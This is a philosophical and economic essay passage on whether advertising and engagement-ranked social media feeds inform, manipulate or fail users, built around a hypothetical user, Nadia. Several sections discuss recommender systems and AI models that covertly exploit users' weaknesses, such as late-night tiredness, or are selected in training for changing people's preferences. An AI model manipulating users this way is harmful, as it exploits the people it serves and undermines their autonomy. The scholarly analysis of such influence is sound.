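Becker and Murphy formalised the complementary view, in which tastes also stay fixed but advertising doesn't have to work by informing people. In *Accounting for Tastes*, a summary from Chicago Booth, his university's business school, Murphy compares an advertisement and its product to popcorn and a film. He and Becker cited a well-known psychological study in which people paid more attention to advertisements for a car after they had bought it. This makes more sense if the advertisements add something to owning the car than if they exist to inform a purchase.

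Write Nadia's utility as *U(x, a, y)*, where *x* is the tonic, *a* its advertising and *y* everything else. The advertising sells tonic if it makes an extra bottle worth more to her, that is, if

$$\frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial x\,\partial a}>0.$$

Whether a consumer is glad of an advertisement depends on the sign of *∂U/∂a*. The mathematics doesn't tie this to whether the advertisement makes her want the product more, and an advertisement can sell mouthwash by making people ashamed or by pleasing them. Becker and Murphy used the usual economic definition of a good to judge whether people gain from an advertisement. People will pay for a good but must be paid to accept a bad. Horror films frighten people but are still goods, because audiences buy tickets.

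Applying this test, they concluded that radio and television advertisements tend to lower audiences' utility by making people anxious, envious or guilty, and that broadcasters have to compensate them with programmes. In the summary from Chicago Booth, Becker says this is in some ways easier to reconcile with how consumers behave than the opposite assumption.

When Galbraith died in 2006, an obituary in the *New York Times* suggested that Becker and Stigler had refuted him on advertising. The Australian economist John Quiggin replied that the model mostly supports Galbraith. It excludes informative advertising from the start, because it assumes that consumers already know their own tastes and everything relevant about the products. What remains is content that sells things, much as salted nuts on a bar sell beer. Some of it improves the product, as when an advert lets the wearer of a pair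 of shoes feel like a basketball star. But making people discontented with what they own works just as well. On the pay test, Quiggin argued, most advertising is a bad, since people sit through it only because they get programmes in return. Billboards are worse, because they take people's attention and give nothing back, and he wanted to tax them at rates comparable to what television stations charge advertisers. (A reader of his blog objected that outdoor advertising often pays for bus shelters, which do give something back.)

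Marginal Revolution's *Did Gary Becker prove that advertising is informative?*, a blog post from the same week's debate, takes a middle position on the model. On its reading, the model shows that advertising which informs nobody can make business sense and sometimes improve welfare, but not how often this happens.

A feed looks much better than a billboard on the pay test. Nobody gives Nadia a television programme in return for looking at her feed. She opens the app herself, so its content seems to be a good. If the content also makes her keener on chess, it resembles popcorn more than Galbraith's demons.

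But when Nadia opens the app, she is choosing the whole feed. Television viewers also switch on their sets unprompted, and Becker and Murphy did not infer from this that viewers like the commercials. Nadia may come for her friends' holiday photographs and put up with their quarrels. To apply the test to the quarrels, we would have to offer her the same feed without them and ask how much she would pay to have one version rather than the other.

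The answer can also depend on what other people are doing. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students to put a price on access to TikTok and Instagram, in experiments with real money. According to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026), students valued four weeks of TikTok at $55 on average when everyone else stayed on it. By the ordinary test of what people will pay, TikTok is clearly a good. But its users would also have paid $24 on average to have it deactivated across the whole campus, and the average was $43 with non-users included. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), which reports the experiments, attributes the difference to students' wish to avoid being left out. A student may pay for TikTok because being the only one without it is unpleasant, just as a buyer of mouthwash may be paying to escape embarrassment.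 The pay test reveals this only if students are also asked what they would pay for everyone to leave the platform.

Self-control causes a more basic difficulty, because the test assumes that a person has one answer. At dinner Nadia would pay a pound for a lock that closed the app at midnight. At one in the morning she would pay a pound to open it, and a platform observes only this second answer. The test therefore counts the late clips as both a bad and a good for her. The dinner answer may well be the one that counts, since she gives it calmly and endorses it again at breakfast. But choosing it requires a judgement about which of her preferences has authority, and the pay test was attractive because it seemed to need no such judgement.

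### What a recommendation tells people

The most straightforward defence of recommender systems is that they help people find what they will like. A catalogue of thousands of films is of little use to someone who can't tell which ones are worth watching. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025) report a large online experiment in which average ratings steered people to the better product when they agreed about quality, but did nothing for their welfare when their tastes differed. Personal recommendations from an algorithm did help when tastes differed. If half of viewers love chess videos and half are bored by them, Nadia would learn almost nothing from an average of three stars, but she might learn a lot from what people with similar tastes enjoyed.

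A recommendation could also work simply by putting an item in front of someone. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) separated these effects in a field experiment on MovieLens, a free, non-commercial site that predicts how its users will rate films but doesn't show any. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and put them in groups of three with neighbouring predictions. They then randomly assigned one film from each group to each of three sets of 250, so that no set suited the user better than another.

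The site recommended films from only one of three sets, showing eight at a time in a row of "top picks". It never recommended films from the second set, but the researchers surveyed users about some of them. The surveys showed each film's title and poster and asked how good users expected it to be and how sure they were. This brought the films to users' attention without the site endorsing them. The surveys also covered some recommended films, so that the researchers could compare beliefs. Films in the third set were neither recommended nor included in the surveys. The experiment ran for about six months in 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 people.

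Users watched 1.2 percent of comparable films in the untreated set. Appearing in a survey raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and being in the recommended set raised it by another 1.8, to about 3.2 percent. So most of the effect came from something other than making people think of the film. The split depends on how one counts viewing. If every new rating counts as a film watched, the survey adds 1.1 points and recommendation another 1.3. But that measure can include old viewings, and seeing a film's poster in a survey may well remind people to rate something they saw years ago.

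Aridor and colleagues attribute the extra viewing to information. Users were more likely to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about, and recommendation made them more likely to open a film's page and read about it, by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2 percent. Yet recommendation had no detectable average effect on what users believed about films they hadn't watched. A small effect appeared only among those who had been unsure beforehand. For someone at the top of the uncertainty scale, which runs from 0 to 1, a recommendation reduced uncertainty by about 0.017 and moved the expected rating about 0.055 points towards the site's prediction. By the study's own estimates of how beliefs relate to viewing, changes of that size would account for roughly a tenth of a percentage point of extra viewing, far less than the 1.8 points observed.

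The measured change might be too small, because a user whom the recommendation fully convinced would watch the film and so drop out of the comparison. Other explanations are also possible, since a top pick could reappear visit after visit, and repeated display may influence people without telling them anything. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, still concludes that information matters more than exposure, and adds that beliefs guide viewing particularly among less experienced consumers. That is what one would expect if recommendations inform users, since novices have more to learn.

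MovieLens is also about the most favourable setting possible, because it earns nothing from what people watch and predicts their ratings, not their clicks. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz, 2025) analyses sellers who recommend a product both to buyers it suits and to some choosy buyers it suits badly. Such advice can leave buyers worse off even if their tastes don't change. The argument that recommenders inform users therefore supports a recommender only as far as its advice is honest.

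### Discovering what one likes

People can learn about films from a recommender, and they may also learn about themselves. On this account, Nadia was always disposed to love chess videos, and her spring ranking was a guess that she later corrected. If so, her summer ranking deserves more weight, for the same reason that we trust a second measurement made with a better instrument.

Whether the instrument is better depends on what the feed has shown her. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, model a consumer with fixed tastes that she doesn't know. She consumes things in bundles, notices how much she enjoyed each bundle, and works out from her whole history how much each part contributed. She learns quickest when she tries one thing at a time and everything equally often. With *n* goods and *t* experiences of equal size, her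 total expected squared error can't fall below

$$\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{t},$$

where σ² measures how much her enjoyment varies for reasons unrelated to the goods. Any bundling makes the error larger, because she can't tell which part of the bundle she liked.

Suppose Nadia's chess clips all come from one very funny presenter. She believes the chess is worth 8 to her and the jokes 3, but the chess is really worth 6 and the jokes 5. She expects 11 from each clip and gets 11, so she can watch hundreds of clips and go on overrating chess. If the jokes were really worth 7, each clip would give her 13, which is 2 more than she expected. If she credited half of that surplus to each part, her estimate for chess would rise from 8 to 9, further from the truth. In the model, a company that knew her errors could choose bundles to produce either result.

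It could also slow her learning, without knowing anything about her errors, by continuing to offer the combinations she has already had most often. Della Lena and colleagues compare this to the tendency of recommender systems to favour popular items. Combinations that break up the usual pattern speed up learning. For Nadia, these might be chess with a dull presenter or gardening with the funny one. A monopolist who cares enough about later sales will help her discover an underrated product if that product is more profitable, but will preserve her mistake if the overrated one is.

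This theory isn't based on data from users, and few people track how they spend their evenings as carefully as it assumes. But it shows that even when a person's tastes are fixed, her latest ranking isn't necessarily her most accurate one. A feed that drops documentaries after she skips two of them may be recording a preference it never gave her a fair chance to form.

### Prediction and benefit

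In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Shoshana Zuboff argued that technology companies wrong people by collecting data about them to predict and control their behaviour. She held that freedom requires some uncertainty about the future, and that prediction on this scale removes that uncertainty. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that Zuboff's outrage is misplaced. He said that users get a lot of excellent software in return for their data, and that he would pay thousands of dollars for it if he had to. In his view, a company that uses data to show people products they like better is influencing them as any business does when it improves what it sells.

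Ngo's examples separate personalisation from harm in both directions. A sleep tracker predicts its owner's behaviour in great detail and gives them more control over their life. *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game about making paperclips, is extremely addictive with no personalisation and no graphics. He agreed that addictive feeds and games are a serious problem, and that personalisation can make them worse, but complained that Zuboff says surprisingly little about them. What matters, he argued, is whether a product benefits or harms the people who use it. (He also expected users to move towards products that serve them better, which depends on whether competition works.)

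This is persuasive against anyone who objects to prediction itself. If X stopped personalising Nadia's feed and showed everyone the most quarrelsome posts in the country, it would know less about her and might easily do her more harm. But "benefit" cannot settle cases where her wants have changed, because the verdict then depends on whether one uses her old ranking or her new one. Ngo's criterion works well for the sleep tracker and the paperclip game because hardly anyone disputes the verdict. With chess, one has to either assume, as Stigler and Becker do, that she had a single ranking all along, or choose between the two.

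Ngo noticed a related gap in Zuboff's discussion of *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a community that uses behavioural conditioning to teach its members self-control and other virtues. Zuboff treats the novel as a warning. Ngo understood why such conditioning makes people uneasy, but he wanted an argument that it is bad, since it makes the members better at living as they would like. The danger he found most convincing was that a government could use such methods to stay in power.

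### Telling information from persuasion

All these defences distinguish between changing what people know and changing what they want. Reading an advertisement or post, or counting the facts in it, is not enough to show which it did to the person who saw it. Stigler and Becker observed that a plain, accurate offer to sell a dollar bill for ten cents would be highly persuasive, and that even an absurd claim that Napoleon would have won with the advertiser's machine gun contains the information that machine guns did not exist in his day. They concluded that any distinction must lie in the purpose or the effect. *Information content of advertising* (2025) finds that larger brands put less information in their advertisements and that advertisements comparing rival products contain more. It also notes that most research on the question has decided in advance whether the advertising was informative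 or persuasive.

One test of effect is whether the person would still have the want if fully informed. If Nadia buys the tonic because she thinks it cures colds, she will stop when she learns that it doesn't. Another test is whether the want would fade if the exposure stopped. The table applies both tests to possible reasons for her hour of chess, assuming the feed stops showing her chess but she can still find it elsewhere.

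| What the feed gave her | Would her interest survive full information? | Would it fade without the feed? |
|---|---|---|
| A true belief about chess videos | Yes | Only as she forgets |
| A false belief about them | No | Perhaps not until someone corrects it |
| Skill at following games | Yes | Slowly, as she gets rusty |
| Company, such as friends who discuss the same clips | Yes | Quickly |
| A new taste | Yes | It may or may not |

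The information test is good at finding false beliefs, which everyone in this debate agrees can harm people. It does not separate learning from a change of taste, because both can persist however many facts a person is given. The fading test may show that an interest depends on the feed, but dependence is not always a problem. Popcorn sales would fall if cinemas closed, but that would not show that cinemas had tricked people into eating popcorn. An interest that lasts could be the best thing the feed ever gave her, or the change that someone judging by her spring ranking would most regret.

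To test whether Nadia has acquired a new taste or only new information, one could find someone who shared her spring ranking, tell him everything she has since learned about chess videos, and see whether he now ranks them first. If he still preferred documentaries, what he was told could not explain her change. But she also knows how it feels to follow a close game to the end, and he can learn that only by watching. By the time he has watched enough to know, the feed may have changed his tastes too.

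## The view that the wrong lies in how the want is produced

Nadia might object to how her feed gave her a taste for chess even if the taste has done her only good. The economists compared her position before and after the change, but an objection to the process doesn't require showing that she ended up worse off. The objection usually appeals to autonomy, a person's capacity to govern herself by her own judgement. Autonomy also affects blame. Vaidya's *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer*, an introduction to a set of readings, gives the example of a hair product that pollutes. A buyer who knew about the pollution is partly responsible for it, but a buyer whom the advertiser manipulated arguably is not.

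### An adventure in paradise

Revlon advertised a cosmetics colour called Pongo Peach as an "adventure in paradise". Advertisers call such claims puffery. Nobody takes them literally, but they link a product to something people deeply want. Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, concluded that such techniques sometimes override buyers' autonomy but usually don't. Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire*, answered him point by point.

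Arrington accepted Hayek's observation that people pick up most of their tastes from others, and concluded that a desire can be a person's own even if an advertisement caused it. He argued that a desire is a person's own if they endorse it. He took this idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about other desires, such as wanting not to want the cigarette. A kleptomaniac who seeks treatment disowns the urge to steal. But if a man sees a commercial for Grecian Formula 16, suddenly wants to look younger and is content with that desire, it is his own, even if he never felt it before. Arrington thought most desires that come from advertising were like this, citing as evidence that he often bought the same product again without regret.

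Crisp replied that repeat purchases prove little, because very effective manipulation would produce them too. He also thought that many people have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated "without our knowledge, and for no good reason". A desire that an advertiser has secretly planted conflicts with this one, even if the buyer is otherwise content. The second-order desire is compatible with unnoticed influence that has a good reason. A skilled actor, for example, works on an audience through body language that it doesn't consciously notice, but the audience came to the theatre for exactly this and accepts it.

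Some people say they don't mind if advertisers manipulate them. Crisp suggested that they ought to mind, and that not minding may itself be a sign of profound manipulation. This makes his argument hard to test, since both complaint and contentment count as evidence of manipulation. It also shifts the question from what people endorse to what they should endorse.

He was more convincing about puffery. Arrington had said that buyers of Pongo Peach really do get a feeling of adventure, and that they would stop buying it if they didn't. Crisp asked readers to imagine an advertisement that openly told people who wanted a feeling of adventure to use this brand of cosmetics. He expected it to fail, although the same pitch might sell a course in mountain climbing. If so, the link between the cosmetics and adventure works only as long as buyers don't examine it. (That can't be the whole test of manipulation,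 because jokes also stop working when someone explains them.)

Arrington and Crisp also disagreed about what counts as control. For Arrington, one person controls another's behaviour if he intends her to act in a certain way, his intention brings the act about, and he means to ensure that every condition necessary for it is met. By this definition, brainwashers control people but teachers do not. Cosmetics firms don't either, because they rely on a desire for adventure that the customer already has. Crisp's counterexample was an Evil Genius who puts electrodes in a man's brain and makes him dance a jig by linking dancing to a desire for power he already has. The man believes he is dancing because he likes it. The Genius did not create the desire for power, so by Arrington's definition he isn't controlling the man, which is surely wrong. Crisp proposed that control means causing people to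 act for reasons they could not accept as good ones. A student can find out how she came by her beliefs and still hold them, but a victim of brainwashing can't.

Both philosophers relied on a report that a New Jersey cinema had sold far more ice cream after flashing advertisements on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. Aylsworth points out in *Autonomy and Manipulation* that nobody has replicated the result and that the original study was a hoax. Without that evidence, Crisp's case relies more on his claim that ordinary advertisements work through unconscious desires, which he supports with examples but no measurements.

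Arrington conceded in a note that advertisers would be controlling people if they intentionally moulded people's basic tastes rather than selling them things that suited the tastes they already had. If Nadia's feed has given her a basic taste for quarrelling, it has done more than a lipstick advertisement does, though perhaps nobody intended it.

### Endorsement that the feed also produced

Frankfurt's account, and a similar one by Gerald Dworkin, face a problem when the same influence produces both a desire and the approval of it. Aylsworth describes an argument by Richard Lippke that advertising promotes a whole consumer way of life along with individual products, so people who have absorbed it can be expected to approve of their desires for the products. Similarly, a feed could make Nadia keen on political arguments while repeatedly showing her people who say that good citizens argue online.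 She would then endorse her new desire wholeheartedly. Asking whether she also endorses her endorsement doesn't help, because the feed may have produced that too, and the same problem arises at every further level.

*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two responses to this regress. Structural accounts, such as Frankfurt's, concern how a person's desires fit together now. Procedural accounts, such as those of Dworkin and John Christman, also require that the desires came about in the right way. In Christman's version, as Aylsworth describes it, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. A brainwashed cult member might approve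 of everything the cult did to her and still fail these conditions.

Aylsworth thinks Christman's account explains why some manipulation is acceptable. He imagines two people who get their news from social media. Maya's feed uses her unconscious fears to keep her reading and to sell her things she does not need. Ricardo has told his site that he wants a wide range of viewpoints, but he keeps going back to a few partisan outlets. The site discovers that he has an unconscious desire for sex appeal and gives him the impression that well-read people are attractive, and he begins to read more widely. By Crisp's four tests, both sites seem to act wrongly. On Christman's account, Maya's site acts wrongly because she would have resisted if she had seen what was happening, but whether Ricardo's does depends on how he would have reacted. He might be pleased, like a smoker who asks a hypnotist to cure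 her by whatever means work. He might also find it repugnant, in which case his new desire isn't autonomous either.

This account is harder to apply to a gradual change. If someone showed Nadia in the summer exactly how the feed had led her to chess, she might not mind, since she now loves chess. The same explanation might have appalled her in the spring. Christman asks whether she would have resisted while the taste was developing, but partway through that process she had already acquired some of the taste. The answer then depends on whether the feed was inhibiting her reflection, and people will disagree about what counts as inhibiting it. Still, an investigator can look for evidence such as what Nadia knew about the feed and how easily she could have stopped, which is much more informative than her approval of the taste today.

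### Three definitions and one feed

Philosophers who study online manipulation have tried to define it more directly. To compare their definitions, suppose Nadia replies to political posts three times as often after eleven at night, when she is tired and lonely. The model behind her feed has learned this pattern and ranks those posts higher at that hour, and by autumn she has come to look forward to the quarrels. Nobody at the company planned this or knows about it. Nadia knows her feed is personalised but has never noticed the pattern.

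Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, recounts one of their examples, a leaked Facebook document about working out when young people feel "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". The influence on Nadia is hidden, and tiredness is clearly a weakness. But another of their 2019 papers adds that the influence must be intentional, and nobody intended to influence Nadia in this way.

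Klenk (2021), in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation is sometimes open. A man who sulks until his sister lends him the car hides nothing from her. Klenk first defined manipulation as careless influence. In a later blog post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, he changed "careless" to "indifferent", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan carefully. Manipulators, on this view, are indifferent to whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. People who share fake news to show which group they belong to are manipulative in this sense, even if they don't want to deceive anyone. Nadia's feed also manipulates her by this definition, because it selects posts she will probably reply to, whether or not they give her any reason to reply. But it selects chess clips on the same basis. The definition seems to cover nearly everything that engagement ranking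 does, so it can't explain why the midnight quarrels seem worse than the chess.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four features on which definitions of manipulation differ, but do not settle on a definition.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. One can look for such incentives by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether any path runs from the system's choices, through the person's state of mind, to the reward. If the reward is the number of replies Nadia writes over a year, such a path exists, because making her fonder of quarrels in March brings more replies in June. If the reward counts only tonight's replies, there is no such path within a single ranking. But engineers retrain and adjust the system, and if they keep the versions that do best over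 several months, they may end up selecting for those that change people in profitable ways.

For Carroll and colleagues, a system has intent only if it reasons or plans about how its behaviour will affect some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for what they build.

Covertness is how unaware the person is of the influence. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, while someone who knows and does not agree is being coerced. The sulking brother's sister fits neither description, because she dislikes what he is doing but remains free to refuse.

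An influence harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Estimating the harm therefore requires choosing an alternative to compare it with. For Nadia, that could be a random feed, a chronological feed, a rival's app or no app at all, and each could give a different answer.

The table applies these ideas to the midnight quarrels and three variations. The last column assumes that manipulation requires all four features, which is the strictest way to combine them.

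| Nadia's feed | Susser and colleagues | Klenk | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows more quarrels at night, and nobody planned it | No, for lack of intention | Yes | No, for lack of intent |
| Does the same, under a notice that explains the pattern | No, because it is no longer hidden | Yes | No |
| Secretly plans over months to make her fond of quarrels | Yes, if a system can have intentions | Yes | Yes, if she is worse off |
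| Secretly plans to give her a taste for chess that benefits her | Yes, if it exploits a weakness and a system can have intentions | Yes | No, for lack of harm |

### Manipulation that nobody intended

Carroll and colleagues describe a test, which Hal Ashton adapted from criminal law, for whether an AI system intends a result. The system must have had alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action will cause it, and benefit from it. Nadia's feed meets these conditions, at least loosely, for her replies, because it predicts them, records them and scores posts by them. It does not meet them for her growing fondness for quarrels, because it makes no prediction about her tastes, though a planning system might. So by this test the feed intends tonight's argument but not the change in what she wants, which is what most concerns someone worried about manufactured wants.

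Klenk does not think manipulation requires intention. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, another of his posts, separates accidental from non-accidental influence and places recommender systems in the second group. If a truck with a chess advertisement happens to pass Nadia's window, its influence on her is accidental. The recommender system's influence is not, because it shows her quarrels at midnight in response to how she behaves at that hour, and would stop if she stopped replying.

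One can also look for the intention in the company. Carroll and colleagues cite Marcia Baron's view that someone can manipulate without intending to, by pursuing an aim while being reckless about the means. The company wants replies, has chosen to reward them heavily, and presumably knows that a model trained on millions of people will learn when they are weakest. If the company never checks whether this happens, it is reckless in roughly Baron's sense. This seems a better account of who is to blame than looking for an intention in the software. But Nadia can object that something used her loneliness to change what she wants, whether or not anybody is to blame.

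### Finding oneself in a feed

Brown considers the subject in terms of authenticity, or being true to oneself, and divides it into two parts. One is volitional alignment, which means acting on desires that one endorses on reflection. A woman who became a lawyer to please her parents but really wants to paint lacks it. The other is self-understanding, which she needs because she must realise that she wants to paint before she can act on that desire.

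Brown argues that feeds undermine volitional alignment by design, because they learn mainly from behaviour, which does not reveal what someone wants on reflection. But this shows only that feeds cannot detect users' second-order desires, and they will still satisfy some of those desires by chance. To show that feeds regularly work against these desires, Brown also needs the claim that the things people find hardest to ignore tend to be things they would rather not want. That claim is plausible for clickbait but much less plausible for chess.

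Brown is more favourable to feeds on self-understanding. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, noticed that Netflix was recommending more and more series with lesbian or bisexual characters and that Spotify had offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". She came to realise that she was bisexual. Brown thinks people learn who they are partly from others who know them well, and that a recommender can sometimes play a similar role because it has records of things they might never tell a friend.

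Casey Doyle objects to "listening to algorithms" about one's own mind. Like insurers, these systems draw conclusions about a person from how similar people behave, but Doyle argues that it is up to each person to decide what she believes and wants. Brown replies that this argument applies only to people who simply accept what the system implies. House treated her recommendations as a question and answered it herself.

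The greater danger is that people misread the feed. Brown imagines Farah, who considers herself a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and starts avoiding her family. In fact, she sees the posts because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Her experience feels much like House's, and people could distinguish the two only with an explanation of why the system chose those posts.

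House's case is also awkward for the view that a feed should give people only what they already endorse. She would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist. If some of the best things a feed does for people come from desires they hadn't yet endorsed, a feed that always deferred to their existing second-order desires would deprive them of those things. The case is awkward for Klenk too. An engagement-driven system would presumably have chosen that playlist without aiming to give her reasons, yet it is hard to see what was wrong with the result or how she reached it.

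### Nudges and respect for choice

Many features of a feed are nudges, which leave every option open. Campbell (2022), in *Nudging and Social Media*, argues that nudges are not wrong in principle. A platform has to arrange its posts somehow, just as a canteen has to put the cake somewhere, so it will influence people whatever it does. People can also easily refuse a nudge, as viewers could when Netflix began to play the next episode automatically in 2012. Under the publicity principle, on which Thaler and Sunstein rely, a designer should do only what they would be willing to defend openly to the people affected. Campbell applies this principle to Facebook's notifications, and doubts that many users would be put off to learn that these are meant to bring them back to the site.

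These arguments work better for a canteen than for a personalised feed. A feed has to put posts in some order, but it doesn't have to use any particular one. X, for example, could have given replies a weight of 2 instead of 5. Refusing one clip is easy for Nadia, but she may have to refuse a hundred in an evening, from a system that learns which ones she finds hardest to refuse. Campbell discusses T. M. Wilkinson's similar worry that people may be formally free to opt out of a nudge but hardly ever do so because it is so powerful. He suggests that the designer should sincerely want anyone who would rather leave to be free to leave, as a restaurant owner can hope for customers without wanting to trap people who aren't hungry.

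The publicity principle gives an odd result for feeds. X has published its weights, so in a sense it has defended its ranking in public. But a company cannot defend the pattern behind Nadia's midnight quarrels, because nobody there knows it exists.

Campbell gives one good reason to distrust the feeling that nudges are manipulative. In a study he cites, American liberals and conservatives each disapproved of nudging when the researchers illustrated it with a policy from the other side, and so did sitting mayors. Some unease about feeds may likewise be dislike of what they promote.

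Campbell argues that nudging is justified because it helps people, so the real wrong lies in nudging them towards something bad for them. His clearest example is Instagram's promotion of eating-disorder content to girls who had searched for posts about health and exercise, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021. He also holds that spending more time on social media is itself bad for people, although he cites a review that found both good and bad effects. On his account, Nadia has no complaint about a nudge that did her good, whereas Crisp thought she could still complain.

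### Whether the company's motive matters

Aylsworth thinks most people would not accept an advertiser's wish for profit as a good reason to manipulate their desires. Ricardo might accept what his site did because it served a goal he had chosen, even if the site also made money from it. Campbell gives the motive less weight. He holds companies to the same duty to promote well-being as everyone else, so he judges a nudge by whether it helps or harms people, even when the company profits from it or means well.

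Selling for profit does not by itself seem to wrong anyone. In an essay reprinted in Vaidya's collection, Tibor Machan defends merchants who don't tell customers that a shop down the road is cheaper. Job applicants don't list their rejections either, and strangers trading with each other can be expected to look after themselves. But he does not extend this defence to a merchant who sells a tyre without mentioning a defect. A tyre is for driving on, so anyone who sells a defective one as a tyre is in effect lying about what it is.

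X calls its ranked feed "For You". If users reasonably take this to mean that X has picked the posts for their benefit, ranking posts by the replies they will provoke looks more like the defective tyre than like silence about a cheaper shop. If everyone understands that the feed is there to hold their attention, it is more like an ordinary sales pitch. The profit motive matters because it gives the company a reason not to correct any misunderstanding.

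### Wrong, harmful or both

An influence can be wrong even if it does no harm apart from the loss of autonomy. Suppose the feed had used Nadia's loneliness at night to draw her into chess, and she now plays at a club, has made friends there and is better off by both her spring and her summer rankings. On both Crisp's and Christman's views, she has grounds for complaint if she would have resisted had she known. Crisp considered the loss of autonomy very bad in itself. He thought nobody would let him run their life, even if he could prove that they would get more of everything else they valued.

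It is less clear how much this damage to autonomy weighs against good results. In *A World without Advertising?*, a later blog post, Crisp called the goods that persuasive advertising produces insignificant compared with the damage, and recommended a year-long worldwide ban. A reader then asked about televised charity appeals, which also work on people's emotions. Crisp answered that giving non-autonomously is still better than not giving. This is sensible, but it implies that a good enough result can outweigh the wrong.

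An influence can also be harmful without being wrong. If Nadia's brother teaches her chess and warns her that it once took over his life, she may still lose sleep and friends to it, but he has not manipulated her. A feed might also harm her without manipulating her if she had asked it for more chess and it had explained each recommendation, though Campbell would still object if it kept nudging her towards something that was bad for her.

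The midnight quarrels are both wrong and harmful if they exploit Nadia's tiredness in a way she would reject and leave her worse off. Tracking her sleep and mood might reveal the harm from the quarrels, or from her brother's lessons, but it would not reveal whether she was wronged in the chess club case. To learn that, someone would have to find out how the feed chose her clips, tell her, and see whether she minded.

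## The view that feeds fail the wants people already have

When Nadia watches another clip at one in the morning, she already wants to be asleep. We can say this is bad for her without showing that the feed gave her a new taste, told her something false or manipulated her. Some economists and computer scientists think much of the harm from engagement ranking is of this ordinary kind. In their view, users' wants stay the same, but users often act on impulse, and the platform treats the impulse as what they want and shows them more of whatever set it off.

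This view avoids Dixit and Norman's problem of choosing between earlier and later tastes, because Nadia prefers sleep to a late clip in both spring and summer. Its defenders do have to explain why her wish to sleep counts for more than her wish to watch, when she has both at once. If people are failing to do what they want, some of them should also be willing to pay for help, and researchers can check whether they are.

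### Two selves on one visit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) turned the idea into a model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Their example is a party guest who empties the host's bowl of potato chips. Like the host, the platform in their model means well. It aims only to make users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay, so it assumes that longer visits are better. Any harm in the model comes from that assumption, not from greed.

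Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, allowing for the risk that the impulsive self will keep the user there. Kleinberg and colleagues measure the user's welfare by what the reflective self gets out of the visit.

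Three numbers describe the feed. *p*, called "moreishness", is the chance that an item hooks the user's impulsive self. *q*, the span of her interest, is the chance that her reflective self still wants more after an item. *v* is the average value of an item to her reflective self while it still wants more. A fourth number, *W*, is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere.

A visit then has two parts. In the first, Nadia still wants more. This part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item leaves her better off by *v* − *W*. In the second, she has had enough but stays until an item fails to hook her. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, which give her nothing and cost her *W* each. Adding the two parts gives the expected number of items, *T*, and her expected net gain, *S*:

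$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If *S* would be negative, she doesn't open the app, and both numbers are zero.

Suppose each clip is worth 2 to Nadia while she wants more, and the time it takes would be worth 1 to her if spent elsewhere. The table shows her current feed and two ways of changing it.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Clips she wants | Clips after that | Total clips | Net gain |
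|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present feed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Clips that are harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Clips that hold her interest for longer | 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen her visit from six clips to nine, but one reduces what she gets from it by three-quarters and the other increases it by three-quarters. A platform that records only the length of visits can't tell which change it has made.

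If the platform keeps making clips harder to stop watching, her visits grow to ten clips when *p* reaches five-sixths. At that point she gains nothing on average, and with a slightly higher *p* she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only *p*, the feed with the longest visits always leaves the user with zero gain. They think this may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

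### When longer visits are better

A lively commentator makes a chess clip harder to stop watching but also more enjoyable, so a platform shouldn't necessarily make its clips as easy to stop watching as possible. Suppose that each clip is worth 2 + 0.8*p* to Nadia, with *q* still at 0.8. With *p* at zero, she watches five clips and gains 5. With *p* at 0.5, she watches six and gains 6, the most she can get. Beyond that point, she loses more from the extra clips than she gains from the livelier commentary, and when *p* reaches about 0.9 she watches between thirteen and fourteen clips and gains nothing. Engagement is therefore a good guide to Nadia's gain only until *p* reaches 0.5.

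In general, Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than another available feed, then it is more moreish, or it has a longer span and less valuable items, or both. The second case requires no lapse of self-control. Suppose Nadia wants to learn an opening. A good set of short lessons, worth 2 each, keeps her for five clips and gives her a gain of 5. A padded set of lessons, worth 1.2 each, keeps her for ten clips and gives her a gain of 2. She wants every clip she watches, but the platform still prefers the padded set.

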